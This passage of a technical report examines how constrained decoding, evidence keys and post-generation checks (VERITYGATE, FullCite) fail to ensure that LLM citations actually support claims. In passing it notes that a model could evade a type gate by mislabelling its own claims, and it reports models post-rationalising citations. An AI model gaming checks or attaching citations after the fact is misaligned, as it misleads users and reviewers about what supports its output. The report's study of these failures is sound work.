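where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Blocked tokens get a probability of zero, and the division rescales the others so that they add up to one. This step, called masking, changes neither the model's internal weights nor its information about the evidence.

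### What hosted interfaces guarantee

A developer who runs a model locally can apply the mask directly. A customer of a hosted service sends a schema and relies on the provider to enforce it. Anthropic uses constrained decoding to guarantee that responses follow the schema, according to its *Structured outputs*. OpenAI also guarantees this but does not describe the sampler in its guide.

Both kinds of guarantee can fail when a model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit before the output is complete. Vercel's *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* describes the schema as a constraint on completed responses and recommends checking for refusals, errors and token limits before parsing. Without this check, a pipeline could treat a truncated report as complete.

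citeformer's *Guarantees*, the documentation of a library for restricting citations, explains what the customer can't see. With a local model, citeformer itself sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. With OpenAI, Google's Gemini or Mistral, it can establish only that the returned output follows the schema, because the provider's sampler is hidden. The final keys are valid in both cases. But the hosted customer can't tell whether the model chose MFA-01 readily or only after the sampler had blocked something much more probable.

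Anthropic also offers a Citations feature, which links passages of an answer to locations in documents that the developer supplies. The model writes its citations in an internal format, and the service converts them into quoted text and document positions. To get a citation for each field of a report, the developer asks the model for one line per field and parses the lines in code. The code must check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

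citeformer's developers tested their restriction with a prompt that demanded sources 7 and 8 when only six existed. The unrestricted model complied every time, while the restricted one never did. Since the mask makes the forbidden numbers impossible, this shows that the code works as designed, and says nothing about whether the citations it did produce were appropriate.

### Forced citation and the "no evidence" option

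Suppose the model has written "Staff often reuse passwords" in the access review and must now choose a key. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each key is one token and that every key not shown has a probability of zero.

| Key | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| PWD-05, which doesn't exist | 0.70 | 0 |
| MFA-01 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| LOG-03 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Masking removes the invented key, PWD-05, and divides the probability of each real key by their combined probability, 0.30. But neither real key supports a claim about passwords. MFA-01 counts accounts without a second login factor, and LOG-03 gives the retention period for logs. Without the mask, the model would have cited PWD-05 in 70% of runs, and the membership check would have rejected the claim. With the mask, the claim passes the check every time, even though the cited key doesn't support it.

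*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) provides a way to measure how much the mask changes the model's distribution. If α is the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after masking is log(1/α). Here α is 0.30, so the divergence is about 1.2 using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the model had put all its probability on allowed keys. A developer with access to the sampler could flag claims with a low α for review, although a low α can also mean that the model assigned more probability to a slightly different format.

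A more direct remedy is to let the model report that no record supports the claim. The schema could include a value such as NO-EVIDENCE, or a separate type of entry with an empty evidence list and a description of what is missing. Mentioning this option only in the prompt won't work, because if the schema accepts only the keys of real records, the decoder will block the placeholder. Code should also keep these entries out of the findings, since otherwise an unsupported claim could still be published with NO-EVIDENCE as its key.

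OpenAI warns that models may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, because they still try to follow it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence instead. If a developer makes citations compulsory in citeformer, the model must cite the passages it receives even when they are irrelevant. This setting also limits each sentence to 240 characters by default, so that small models eventually reach the citation. Longer sentences end mid-clause with the citation attached.

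Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, studied what models do when they can't satisfy a request and have no permission to decline. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to name from memory ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a discipline whose best-known papers mostly appear at conferences. The prompt required them to fill in every field. Niimi ran each model with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum.

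Without reasoning, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's records and 66.0% of Gemini's were real papers that broke the journal-only rule. With reasoning, these shares fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. However, the share of records that misrepresented a real paper as a journal article rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. One such record listed a NeurIPS conference paper under an IEEE journal, with an invented volume and page range. Entirely fabricated records rose from 20 to 27 out of 250 for GPT-5.2, which could be chance, and from 15 to 30 for Gemini.

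These increases are much smaller than the fall in rule-breaking, so most of the replacements were presumably real journal articles. Reasoning raised the number of fully accurate records from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The new errors are harder to notice, though, because a conference paper with a made-up journal name appears to follow the rule. Niimi recommends allowing "I don't know" or a predefined fallback, but the experiment didn't test this. Its restriction was also in the prompt rather than the decoder, so it's only indirect evidence about masked keys.

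A "no evidence" option also depends on the model giving it a high probability when no valid key supports the claim. Suppose that adding NO-EVIDENCE to the access review changed the model's probabilities to 0.60 for PWD-05, 0.20 for MFA-01, 0.10 for LOG-03 and 0.10 for NO-EVIDENCE. After masking removed PWD-05, the model would output NO-EVIDENCE in a quarter of runs and cite MFA-01 in half.

### How masking distorts whole outputs

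At each step, masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how probable that output would be. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this can cause a model to frequently generate outputs to which it assigns low probability.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through an example in which a grammar accepts 17 strings of five digits: 00000, and all 16 strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. The model considers all strings of this length equally likely, so each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. But the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first digit, and masking allows both. After picking 0, the sampler can only continue to 00000, so that string appears half the time.

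Park and colleagues observed a similar effect when they asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string that ends in 1. The model produced one about 90% of the time when unrestricted, but only 30% of the time under the grammar, because it often started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

To keep the right proportions, the sampler would need to use

Q(t | x) = p(t | x) · c(x, t) / Σₛ p(s | x) · c(x, s)

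where c(x, t) is the probability that the model, writing freely after x and t, would end up with a valid output. Masking treats every value of c above zero as if it were 1. Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually infeasible.

Evidence keys can have the same problem if they share their first token. Suppose PWD-05 and POL-04 both begin with the token "P", and the model assigns the probabilities in the first column.

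| Key | Model's probability | Correctly rescaled | With token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWD-05, which doesn't exist | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| POL-04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| MFA-01 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| LOG-03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The sampler must allow "P" because POL-04 is a valid key. After "P", it blocks the rest of the invented key PWD-05, so the model has to finish POL-04. POL-04 therefore receives almost all the probability of PWD-05, even though it was the least probable real key. If the list of keys is short, a developer with access to the model can avoid this by calculating the probability of each complete key and rescaling those probabilities. Using single-token keys also avoids the problem.

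Longer formats need an approximation. Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and samples repeatedly. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of c along the sampled path, and the results gradually approach the correct distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this can take thousands of samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the delay to formats with many possible errors, since ASAp has to encounter each one separately. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a faster way to sample from the exact distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the grammar during training and rewards the model for good complete outputs.

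These methods preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, which is useful only if those probabilities are sensible. In the example above, the model would still cite MFA-01 for password reuse 60% of the time, even with correct rescaling.

### What FullCite found

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared prompting with constrained decoding on real documents. Their system, FullCite, requires every claim to carry a document identifier and an exact quotation from that document. They tested it with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on three question sets: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 professional and academic fields).

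In the prompted version, the model received only instructions about the format. In the constrained version, an automaton tracked whether the model was writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and limited the next token accordingly. Quoted text had to match the source. If generation failed, the system restarted it up to three times, sampling more randomly each time. The post-hoc version let the model write first, then replaced any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document.

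The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Document F1 compares the cited documents with the correct ones, and snippet F1 compares the quotations with the passages that contain the evidence. Each pair lists the document score first.

| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
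| Qwen, constrained | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Qwen, post-hoc | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma, prompted | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma, constrained | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Gemma, post-hoc | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

Constrained decoding improved the snippet score over prompting in five of six comparisons. Post-hoc alignment scored higher than constrained decoding in all six, though only slightly for Gemma on BioASQ. Snippet scores were below document scores throughout, including with constrained decoding. The models could often name a correct document without finding the right passage in it.

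Requiring exact quotation also caused many failures. After three unsuccessful retries, the system returned a fixed message that it could not answer from the documents. On ASQA, this happened for about 40% of questions with post-hoc alignment and 56.6% with constrained decoding, while prompting led to refusals on 0.2%. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that many ASQA documents lacked an explicit statement to quote, in which case the message was often the right response. Other failures came from trivial copying errors. In one example, the model wrote "culturally responsive" where the source had "culturally responsible", which would have made the constrained system start again. A system that uses evidence keys can avoid these errors if the model writes only the key and software inserts the quotation.

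The models also continued to cite early documents most often under the constraint. Each BioASQ question came with five relevant documents, but the first two received 81.8% of citations in the prompted version, 83.9% with constrained decoding and 82.3% with post-hoc alignment. An even spread would have given them 40%. A closed list ensures that every cited key is on the list, but the order of the list may still influence which key the model cites.

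On yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, constrained decoding raised the share of answers with citations to 90.4%, from 35.6% with prompting, but the answers' F1 score fell from 81.8 to 63.9. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the higher score because the task required a citation and many of the prompted answers had none. The drop still matters to a user who needs the right answer. Both models are small, and larger ones may handle the format better.

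A smaller comparison is even less conclusive. The developer of the open-source library verifiable-rag used the ALCE citation benchmark to compare prompted citations with a schema containing a closed list of sentence identifiers. The library's *Citation flow* reports precision of 0.83 for prompting and 0.67 for the schema, with nearly equal recall (0.47 and 0.48). Its blog post *Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE* reports nearly equal precision on ASQA (0.882 for prompting and 0.885 for the schema), but recall of 0.882 for prompting and 0.953 for the schema.

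The post's headline result is a gain of 4 to 7 F1 points under two judge models, but its detailed figures for ASQA imply a gain of 3.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and a loss of about half a point with Claude Haiku 4.5. The schema required one to three citations per sentence, which could explain both the higher recall in the post and the lower precision in the documentation. The only finding common to both pages is that the schema didn't reduce recall, so they are weak evidence about its overall effect on citation quality.

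### Whether a required format lowers answer quality

Even if the keys are valid, the format might make the answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tam and colleagues, who found that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. One explanation is that a format can force the model to answer before it has finished reasoning.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing with four formats, including JSON. On the reasoning tasks, the six open-weight models lost an average of 3.9 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and another 1.6 points when constrained decoding enforced it. Better sampling methods could recover at most a small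 part of that loss.

Newer commercial models mostly avoided this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average with a required format than without one. GPT-5.4 nano also did well when the prompt only requested a format, and with enforced JSON it gained 2.2 points in mathematics. With enforced XML, it lost 59.4 points on the same problems, so the choice of format can matter a great deal for a particular service. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. A JSON schema probably does little harm to a strong current model's accuracy, although these tests didn't require the models to choose evidence.

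Where there is a loss, Lee and colleagues recovered most of it by letting the model solve the task before formatting the answer. Qwen3-32B's writing score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the draft. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* explains that a draft can also reduce the distortion from masking, because it becomes part of the context for the next step and may lead the model to give more probability to the allowed tokens.

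In the access review, the model could first note which records bear on each point and which points have none, then fill in the schema. If it has already noted that no record covers password reuse, it should be much more likely to choose NO-EVIDENCE. Placing a reasoning field before the evidence field can achieve something similar in a single request, because OpenAI generates fields in the order of the schema. Software should keep these notes out of the registry and the findings.

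*Guidance*, a method presented at ICML 2026, restricts the text as well as the citation. It extracts facts from the documents in advance and compares them with what the model is about to write. When the beginning of a fact matches, the software inserts the rest of the fact and its citation. This raised citation F1 by 11.2% over earlier methods on a benchmark of long documents. For a registry of measurements, SymGen's method, in which code inserts the values, would serve the same purpose.

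## What a key-membership check can and cannot verify

A program can test whether each key in a finished output is authorised, even if constrained decoding did not restrict the keys during generation. This membership check is exact for the keys, but it ignores the claim's text, so a false claim can pass if it cites an authorised key.

### The check and what follows from a pass

A claim consists of a text T and a set Z of cited keys. If A(u, r) is the authorised set for user u and run r, the result of the check is

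pass(T, Z) = 1 if Z ≠ ∅ and Z ⊆ A(u, r), and 0 otherwise

To pass the check, a claim must cite at least one key, and every key it cites must be in the authorised set. Without the first condition, a claim with no citations would pass, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Gupta found a case of this kind in VERITYGATE, the system that explains credit-card choices. Its parser treats missing citation fields as empty lists. One claim contained the phrase "general purchases", which was not on the list of permitted names, but it passed because the model had declared no names or numbers for the software to compare. All three human raters rejected the claim.

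Keys must also be unique. If two records shared the key MFA-01, a claim citing that key could pass the check, but a reader couldn't tell which record it relied on. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which sets out what the record of a decision should preserve, therefore has a rule against duplicate evidence identifiers alongside its membership rules.

If a claim passes the check, every key it cites exists in the registry, is authorised for this output, and is bound to a stored record. These conclusions are only as reliable as the code and ownership labels used to build the authorised set.

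### Why a pass establishes nothing about the text

Whether a claim passes depends only on Z and the authorised set, not on the text T. Suppose T is "14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor" and Z contains only the authorised key MFA-01. The claim passes. If T becomes "It is not true that 14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor" and Z stays the same, the new claim also passes. MFA-01 supports the first claim and contradicts the second, so a pass doesn't imply that the cited record supports the claim.

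The same substitution works with any text and any valid key. A larger registry, better key names or more citations per claim would make no difference, since the result would still depend only on the keys. A program or a person has to compare the text with the record's content to detect the negation.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, expresses the distinction with two predicates. Cited(d, c) means that the agent has asserted that source d supports claim c. Supported(d, c) means that an annotator or judge has found that it does. A citation error is then

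Cited(d, c) ∧ ¬Supported(d, c)

A key-membership check examines only the cited key. It can reject a citation whose key is not authorised, but it can't determine whether the source behind an authorised key supports the claim.

### Six claims with the same valid key

In the access review, evidence key MFA-01 records that 14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor. Each claim in the table cites only that key.

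| Claim | Relation to MFA-01 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor. | Accurate | Pass |
| 14 administrator accounts have no second login factor. | Wrong group of accounts | Pass |
| Most accounts have no second login factor. | Wrong proportion (14 of 220 is about 6%) | Pass |
| Only 14 of 220 active accounts have a second login factor. | Reversed | Pass |
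| The organisation backs up its data every night. | Unrelated | Pass |
| The organisation should delete the 14 accounts. | Recommendation that the record does not justify | Pass |

Some of these errors would also pass a slightly stronger check. The reversed claim contains the right numbers, so a program that only checked whether 14 and 220 appear in the record would accept it. The claim about administrators contradicts ADM-02, which lists nine administrator accounts in total, but the model didn't cite ADM-02. The recommendation identifies the right accounts, but justifying their deletion would require further premises, such as that nobody uses them.

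Unrelated citations occur in practice. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents with search tools gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to one judge model, or 10.6% according to a judge from another model family. In one answer about mRNA vaccines, the agent reported an efficacy of about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial, so only the identifier was wrong.

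An evidence registry would catch some of these errors, since the eye study would fail the membership check unless code had authorised it for that question. A wrong key in the authorised set would still pass.

A key-membership check can't guarantee that claims are well supported, but models that cite valid keys might still write better-supported claims. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored key validity and claim support separately. They gave three models a frozen set of 2,192 records from a public Android dataset and asked each for a forensic report. Three doctoral researchers, all co-authors of the study, split the reports into single factual claims and compared them with the evidence.

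| Model | Valid citations | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 168 of 189 (89%) | 156 of 203 (77%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 of 189 (77%) | 175 of 202 (87%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 of 135 (0%) | 85 of 142 (60%) |

Gemini had the highest share of valid citations, but Qwen had the highest share of supported claims. Llama produced 85 supported claims with no valid citations, so a failed check doesn't show that a claim is false. With only one report per model, the order of the models could be due to chance.

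In a second case, the models received 65 records from a physical phone. The researchers had decided in advance that none of these records justified a reportable finding, but the models still wrote 48 substantive claims. The reviewers judged 8 of them supported, 38 unsupported, 1 contradicted and 1 overstated. A membership check can't detect that there should be no findings, and any of the unsupported claims could have passed it by citing one of the 65 records.

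### Gaps beyond the cited record

A report may leave out an important record even if every claim accurately reflects the records it cites. In the access review, "The system keeps logs for 30 days" is an accurate finding that cites LOG-03. If the report never mentions POL-04, the reader won't learn that policy requires 90 days. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou and Xu, 2026) describes a similar omission, in which an answer cites a supporting passage but leaves out a relationship that changes how the reader should interpret the source. For example, an answer might cite a favourable product test without saying that the manufacturer owns the company that ran it.

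Models can fail to cite evidence they have already found. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investigating cyberattacks. For 22.4% of the scored actions, GPT-6 Astra had obtained sufficient evidence but didn't formally cite it in the report. For another 20.0%, evidence was available but the model never obtained it.

A program can list the authorised keys that no claim cites. The access review has only four records, so a person could quickly decide whether each omission matters. In the public case of Das and colleagues, the report was expected to contain only 27 facts, so most of the unused keys from the 2,192 records would be legitimate omissions.

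The check also misses claims in uncited prose. GPT-4o mini wrote such prose under the ordinary instructions that Jha and colleagues tested, and a check on its citations would have found no invented keys. Software can prevent this by publishing only the text of claims that pass. But a single claim may contain several assertions. "Fourteen accounts have no second factor because staff find it inconvenient" could cite MFA-01 and pass, although the record gives no reason. This is why Das and colleagues split compound statements before scoring them.

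The record itself may also be false. If a scanner misses some accounts, for example, a claim that repeats its count matches the record but misstates the number of accounts. *XScientist* (2026) points out that a matching hash doesn't show that the recorded event took place. *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* therefore limits each record to the change as its cited source represents it.

Finally, the model may have reached its conclusion first and added a key afterwards. The schema in the previous section encourages this, since its text field comes before its evidence field. Even if the evidence field came first, the model could still choose keys to suit an answer it was already likely to give. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that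 four of the six models they tested cited sources for between 89% and 100% of the claims they had answered from memory.

Timestamps can expose some evidence chosen to justify a decision after the fact. *Record Sufficiency* requires evidence to have an observation time no later than the decision it supports. This rule catches a measurement taken afterwards to justify the decision. It doesn't catch an older record that the model selected after making the decision, and the membership check doesn't distinguish that record from one the model used to decide.

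### Evidence from the wrong case

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested what happens when every available key leads to irrelevant evidence. The study used 60 passages from 11 AI policy documents, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. For each passage, a language model called the auditor wrote a structured report on the issues, the actors and their obligations. The auditor had to quote the passage and cite entries from a package of evidence supplied with it.

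The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. Yoo kept the auditor, the passages and the instructions the same and varied only the package. There were ten versions, which gave 600 reports, and human reviewers scored the 240 reports from four of them:

- The surface package contained sentences that a program had selected from the passage by counting words such as "risk" and "compliance".
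- The internal package contained the output of interpretability tools, which try to describe a neural network's internal activity in readable terms. Yoo applied them to another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. One tool attached labels such as "transparency" to patterns of activity, and another listed words associated with the model's intermediate calculations.
- The hybrid package combined the surface and internal packages.
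- The swapped package had the same format as the internal package, but its contents came from a different case. The auditor was not told about the swap.

Yoo's structural check tested whether every cited identifier was in the supplied package. This is the membership check's subset test without the requirement of at least one key. The software ran it after correcting citation errors, so the result doesn't show how often the auditor originally invented an identifier. Swapped reports could pass in full because the software took the list of valid identifiers from the swapped package.

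Citation counts barely revealed the problem. Reports averaged 10.13 citations with the internal package and 9.65 with the swapped one. The auditor cited 93.2% of the available activity labels when they came from the right case and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one. It apparently cited labels because they were easy to read, regardless of relevance.

To judge quality, reviewers wrote a brief for each passage without seeing any reports or evidence packages. The brief listed the issues, actors and obligations that a good report should identify. They then scored the reports from 1 to 5. Five reviewers helped write and verify the briefs and score the reports. The table shows average scores. Higher is better except for misuse, which measures overreading, excessive citation and reliance on irrelevant internal evidence.

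| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Swapped | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 swapped reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. They were mostly right about the policy because the auditor still had the correct passage, but their internal evidence came from a different case. For example, a report on Chinese rules about confidentiality and complaints correctly identified the confidentiality duty but cited evidence about transparency from another case. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that their evidence was weak. A reader who checked only their conclusions and whether their citations were valid would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

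The count of 39 depends only on the correctness scores, because all 60 swapped reports received the worst possible misuse score. The design made that score nearly inevitable, since all the reports' internal evidence came from the wrong case. All 39 scored exactly 4 for correctness and another 20 scored 3, so a one-point difference in judgement could change the count considerably. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, although 91% of their scores were within a point of each other. They agreed much more closely on misuse, with a weighted kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.88, compared with 0.25 for correctness.

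The type of evidence also limits the result. Labels such as "transparency" could apply to many policies, so a swap is harder to notice than it would be with a count of login accounts. The internal evidence's misuse score of 2.50 suggests that it was of doubtful value even when it came from the right case. Yoo tested only one auditor model, and a larger one might have recognised the mismatch. The study didn't test whether human auditors would be misled.

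The swapped keys would have failed the check if every record had carried its case number and the code had authorised only records from the current case. That precaution catches software that assembles the wrong package, but it would not stop the auditor from citing irrelevant records from the right case.

### Why the check is still worth running

The membership check is exact and repeatable, and it requires no threshold tuning or judgement. On one processor core, VERITYGATE typically took about 9 microseconds to check 14 claims, including three further tests of names, numbers and evidence types. The check may reject few claims from a capable model, since Gupta counted only one to six invented keys per 150 outputs, but omitting it would save little computing time.

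Separating the key-membership check from the evaluation of meaning also helps a developer find the cause of an error. Rashno and Zulkernine (2026), in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*, do this in a system that infers emotions from video clips. Ordinary code confirms that each cited observation exists and that its hash hasn't changed. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then tests whether the observation supports the claim. The code can detect a citation to a missing video frame but not whether the evidence supports "the speaker appears frustrated", and the two kinds of error need different repairs.

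The main benefit for a human reviewer is being able to go straight to the record a claim cites. Someone who doubts that most accounts lack a second factor can open MFA-01, read "14 of 220" and reject the claim in seconds. If the claim cited PWD-05 instead, the reviewer would find no record and might not know whether the model had invented the key or someone had deleted the record.

The reviewer has to open the record. Jeong hypothesises that a working link to the wrong paper may be more dangerous than an invented reference because readers are more inclined to trust it. Gupta warns against presenting a "verified" label as a guarantee of complete factual accuracy. "Cited record found" would be a more accurate label for a claim that has passed only the membership check.

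Software should also record when nobody has assessed whether a source supports a claim. *MagTrace* (2026), which examines scientific literature on magnetic order, first checks that a cited paper exists and then compares the citation with the paper's abstract. If the database has no abstract, the citation still keeps the credit it received because the paper exists. In an evidence-keyed report, a status such as "support not assessed" would prevent readers from mistaking that credit for a finding that the paper supports the claim.

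## Checking types, names, numbers and quotations after generation

Besides checking that each cited key is authorised, a program can compare the names, numbers and quotations in a claim with the stored records, and require each type of claim to cite a particular type of evidence. These additional checks find many errors that the key check misses, but they compare parts of a sentence and don't interpret it as a whole.

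### What each check compares

The examples in the table come from the invented access review. The row on evidence types assumes that every recommendation must cite a policy record.

| Check | What goes in | What the program compares | Bad claim that passes | Sound claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted names | Names of people, systems or groups in the claim | Each name with a list taken from the evidence | "14 administrator accounts have no second factor", because ADM-02 mentions administrator accounts | "14 logins lack two-step verification", because it uses synonyms |
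| Exact numbers | Numbers in the claim | Each number with the numbers in the evidence | "Only 14 of 220 active accounts have a second factor" | "About 6% of active accounts have no second factor", because no record contains 6 |
| Required evidence type | The claim's type and its cited keys | The types of the cited records with the type the rule demands | "Delete the 14 accounts", citing MFA-01 and POL-04 | "Find out why three administrator accounts are unused", citing only ADM-02 |
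| Verbatim quotation | Quoted words and the cited record | The quoted words with the record's text | An exact quotation of the log policy, offered as proof that the system follows it | A quotation with one misplaced comma |

To check the names and numbers in a claim, the program first has to identify them. It can extract them from the text, but this is hard for names because people write them in so many ways. Alternatively, the model can list them in separate fields beside the text. This makes the comparison trivial, but the program won't check anything the model leaves off the list.

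### VERITYGATE: four checks on credit-card explanations

Gupta chose separate fields for VERITYGATE, which explains credit-card recommendations. An optimiser computes the best combination of one to three cards for a user's spending profile. Code turns the result into typed evidence records, usually 14 to 22 per case. A "winner by category" record gives the best card for a category such as dining, and a "fee break-even" record relates a card's annual fee to the amount needed to recover it.

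The language model receives these records and returns a list of claims. Each claim has a text, a claim type, and lists of the keys, names and numbers it relies on. A program then applies four tests, or gates:

1. Every cited key must exist in the evidence.
2. Every declared name must be on the list of permitted names.
3. Every declared number must match a permitted number character for character. The integers 0 to 3 are always permitted.
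4. The cited records must include the type that the claim type requires. A comparison of cards must cite a "winner by category" record, for example, and a justification of a fee must cite a "fee break-even" record.

Two of the six claim types have no evidence rule. The model labels its own claims, so it could avoid the fourth gate by labelling a claim as one of those two types.

Gupta tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 spending profiles with three goals each. Every model explained every case twice, once with the full evidence and once with only a short summary of the result. This gave 900 instances in each of the two main settings, without repair and with one repair pass. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the 150 explanations per model that used the full evidence.

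Even before repair, the models rarely invented keys, with 1 from Sonnet and 6 from GPT-4o mini. Number errors ranged from none for Sonnet to 388 for GPT-4o mini, with 182 for Llama. Each model made between 885 and 985 type errors. A membership check alone would therefore have passed nearly all the claims that VERITYGATE rejected.

The prompt partly explains the type errors. It showed each record's type but not which type each claim needed, so the models had to infer the rules. In a smaller rerun that logged the citations, 138 of 139 claims with type errors cited a record of the wrong type. The repair message stated the broken rule, but 652 to 841 type errors per model remained after repair, so missing instructions can't be the whole explanation. Gupta suggests constrained decoding as the next step. A schema could allow only "fee break-even" keys for a fee justification, although the model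 might then cite one that doesn't fit the claim.

The next table shows the effect of one repair pass. Survival is the share of claims that passed all four gates. The last column is the number of passing claims divided by the survival rate.

| Model | Survival, before → after | Passing claims per explanation | All claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 | 8.1 → 6.2 |
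| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 | 10.7 → 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 | 13.7 → 12.3 |

Survival rose for all three models, though Llama's gain could be chance. But the number of passing claims fell for Llama and Sonnet, and GPT-4o mini's small increase could also be chance. Repair mostly produced shorter lists. Gupta attributes this to models dropping claims they can't support. The selection rule may also contribute, because the software keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims, which favours shorter lists. A second repair pass with Sonnet had no clear effect.

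Reporting only the survival rate can also mislead, because it would reward a model for writing very little. GPT-4o mini had a higher survival rate without the full evidence (26.1%) than with it (19.7%), because it wrote fewer claims and mentioned fewer names and numbers. But the user received fewer passing claims per explanation, 1.29 instead of 1.60.

### Why a rejection rate is not an error rate

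Before repair, VERITYGATE rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims, 59.9% of Llama's and 47.9% of Sonnet's. It rejects even true claims if they cite a related record of the wrong type or format a number differently, so these percentages do not measure how much of the prose was false. After repair, all 841 of Sonnet's rejected claims broke a type rule, and only one also contained an unpermitted number.

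Gupta ran two small studies to compare the gates with human judgement. In one, three raters judged whether every name and number in each of 25 claims appeared in the evidence. Of these claims, 10 had passed and 15 had failed one of the first three gates. The majority agreed with the program on only half of the 24 claims that had a majority verdict, about what chance would produce. The raters agreed with one another 74% of the time on average.

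The program rejected four claims that all three raters accepted, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. It accepted one claim that all three rejected, the "general purchases" claim from the previous section, which had empty citation fields. Gupta concludes that the program needs a standard number format and a check on the prose itself. These five unanimous cases are fewer than half of the 12 disagreements, so those changes would leave others unexplained.

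The other study covered the type rules. The same number of raters saw 25 claims that had failed the fourth gate, along with the types of the cited records, and judged whether such records could reasonably support each claim. Most raters agreed with the program on 22 claims. One rater was more lenient and accepted records of total amounts as support for comparisons between cards. Most of these rejections therefore reflected a real mismatch between claim and evidence, even if the claim was true. Every claim in the sample had failed, so the study can't measure how often the type rules pass a bad citation.

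A model judge could not replace the raters. GPT-4o compared 150 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation was written with the full evidence and filtered by the gates, and the other was written from the summary and left unfiltered. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and chose the first explanation in 83% of the 300 calls. Overall, it leaned towards the unfiltered explanations, but it had no access to the evidence, so its preference doesn't show which were more accurate.

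### Numbers from the wrong record

VERITYGATE compares each declared number with a single pool of every number in the evidence, typically 80 to 110 values. Suppose the access review did the same, and the model wrote "9 accounts have no second factor", citing MFA-01, when the correct count is 14. The claim would still pass, because 9 is the number of administrator accounts in ADM-02.

Let K be the set of all keys in the registry, Z the keys that the claim cites, and N(k) the numbers in record k. A pooled check accepts a number n if

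n ∈ ⋃ N(k) for k ∈ K

A scoped check accepts it only if

n ∈ ⋃ N(k) for k ∈ Z

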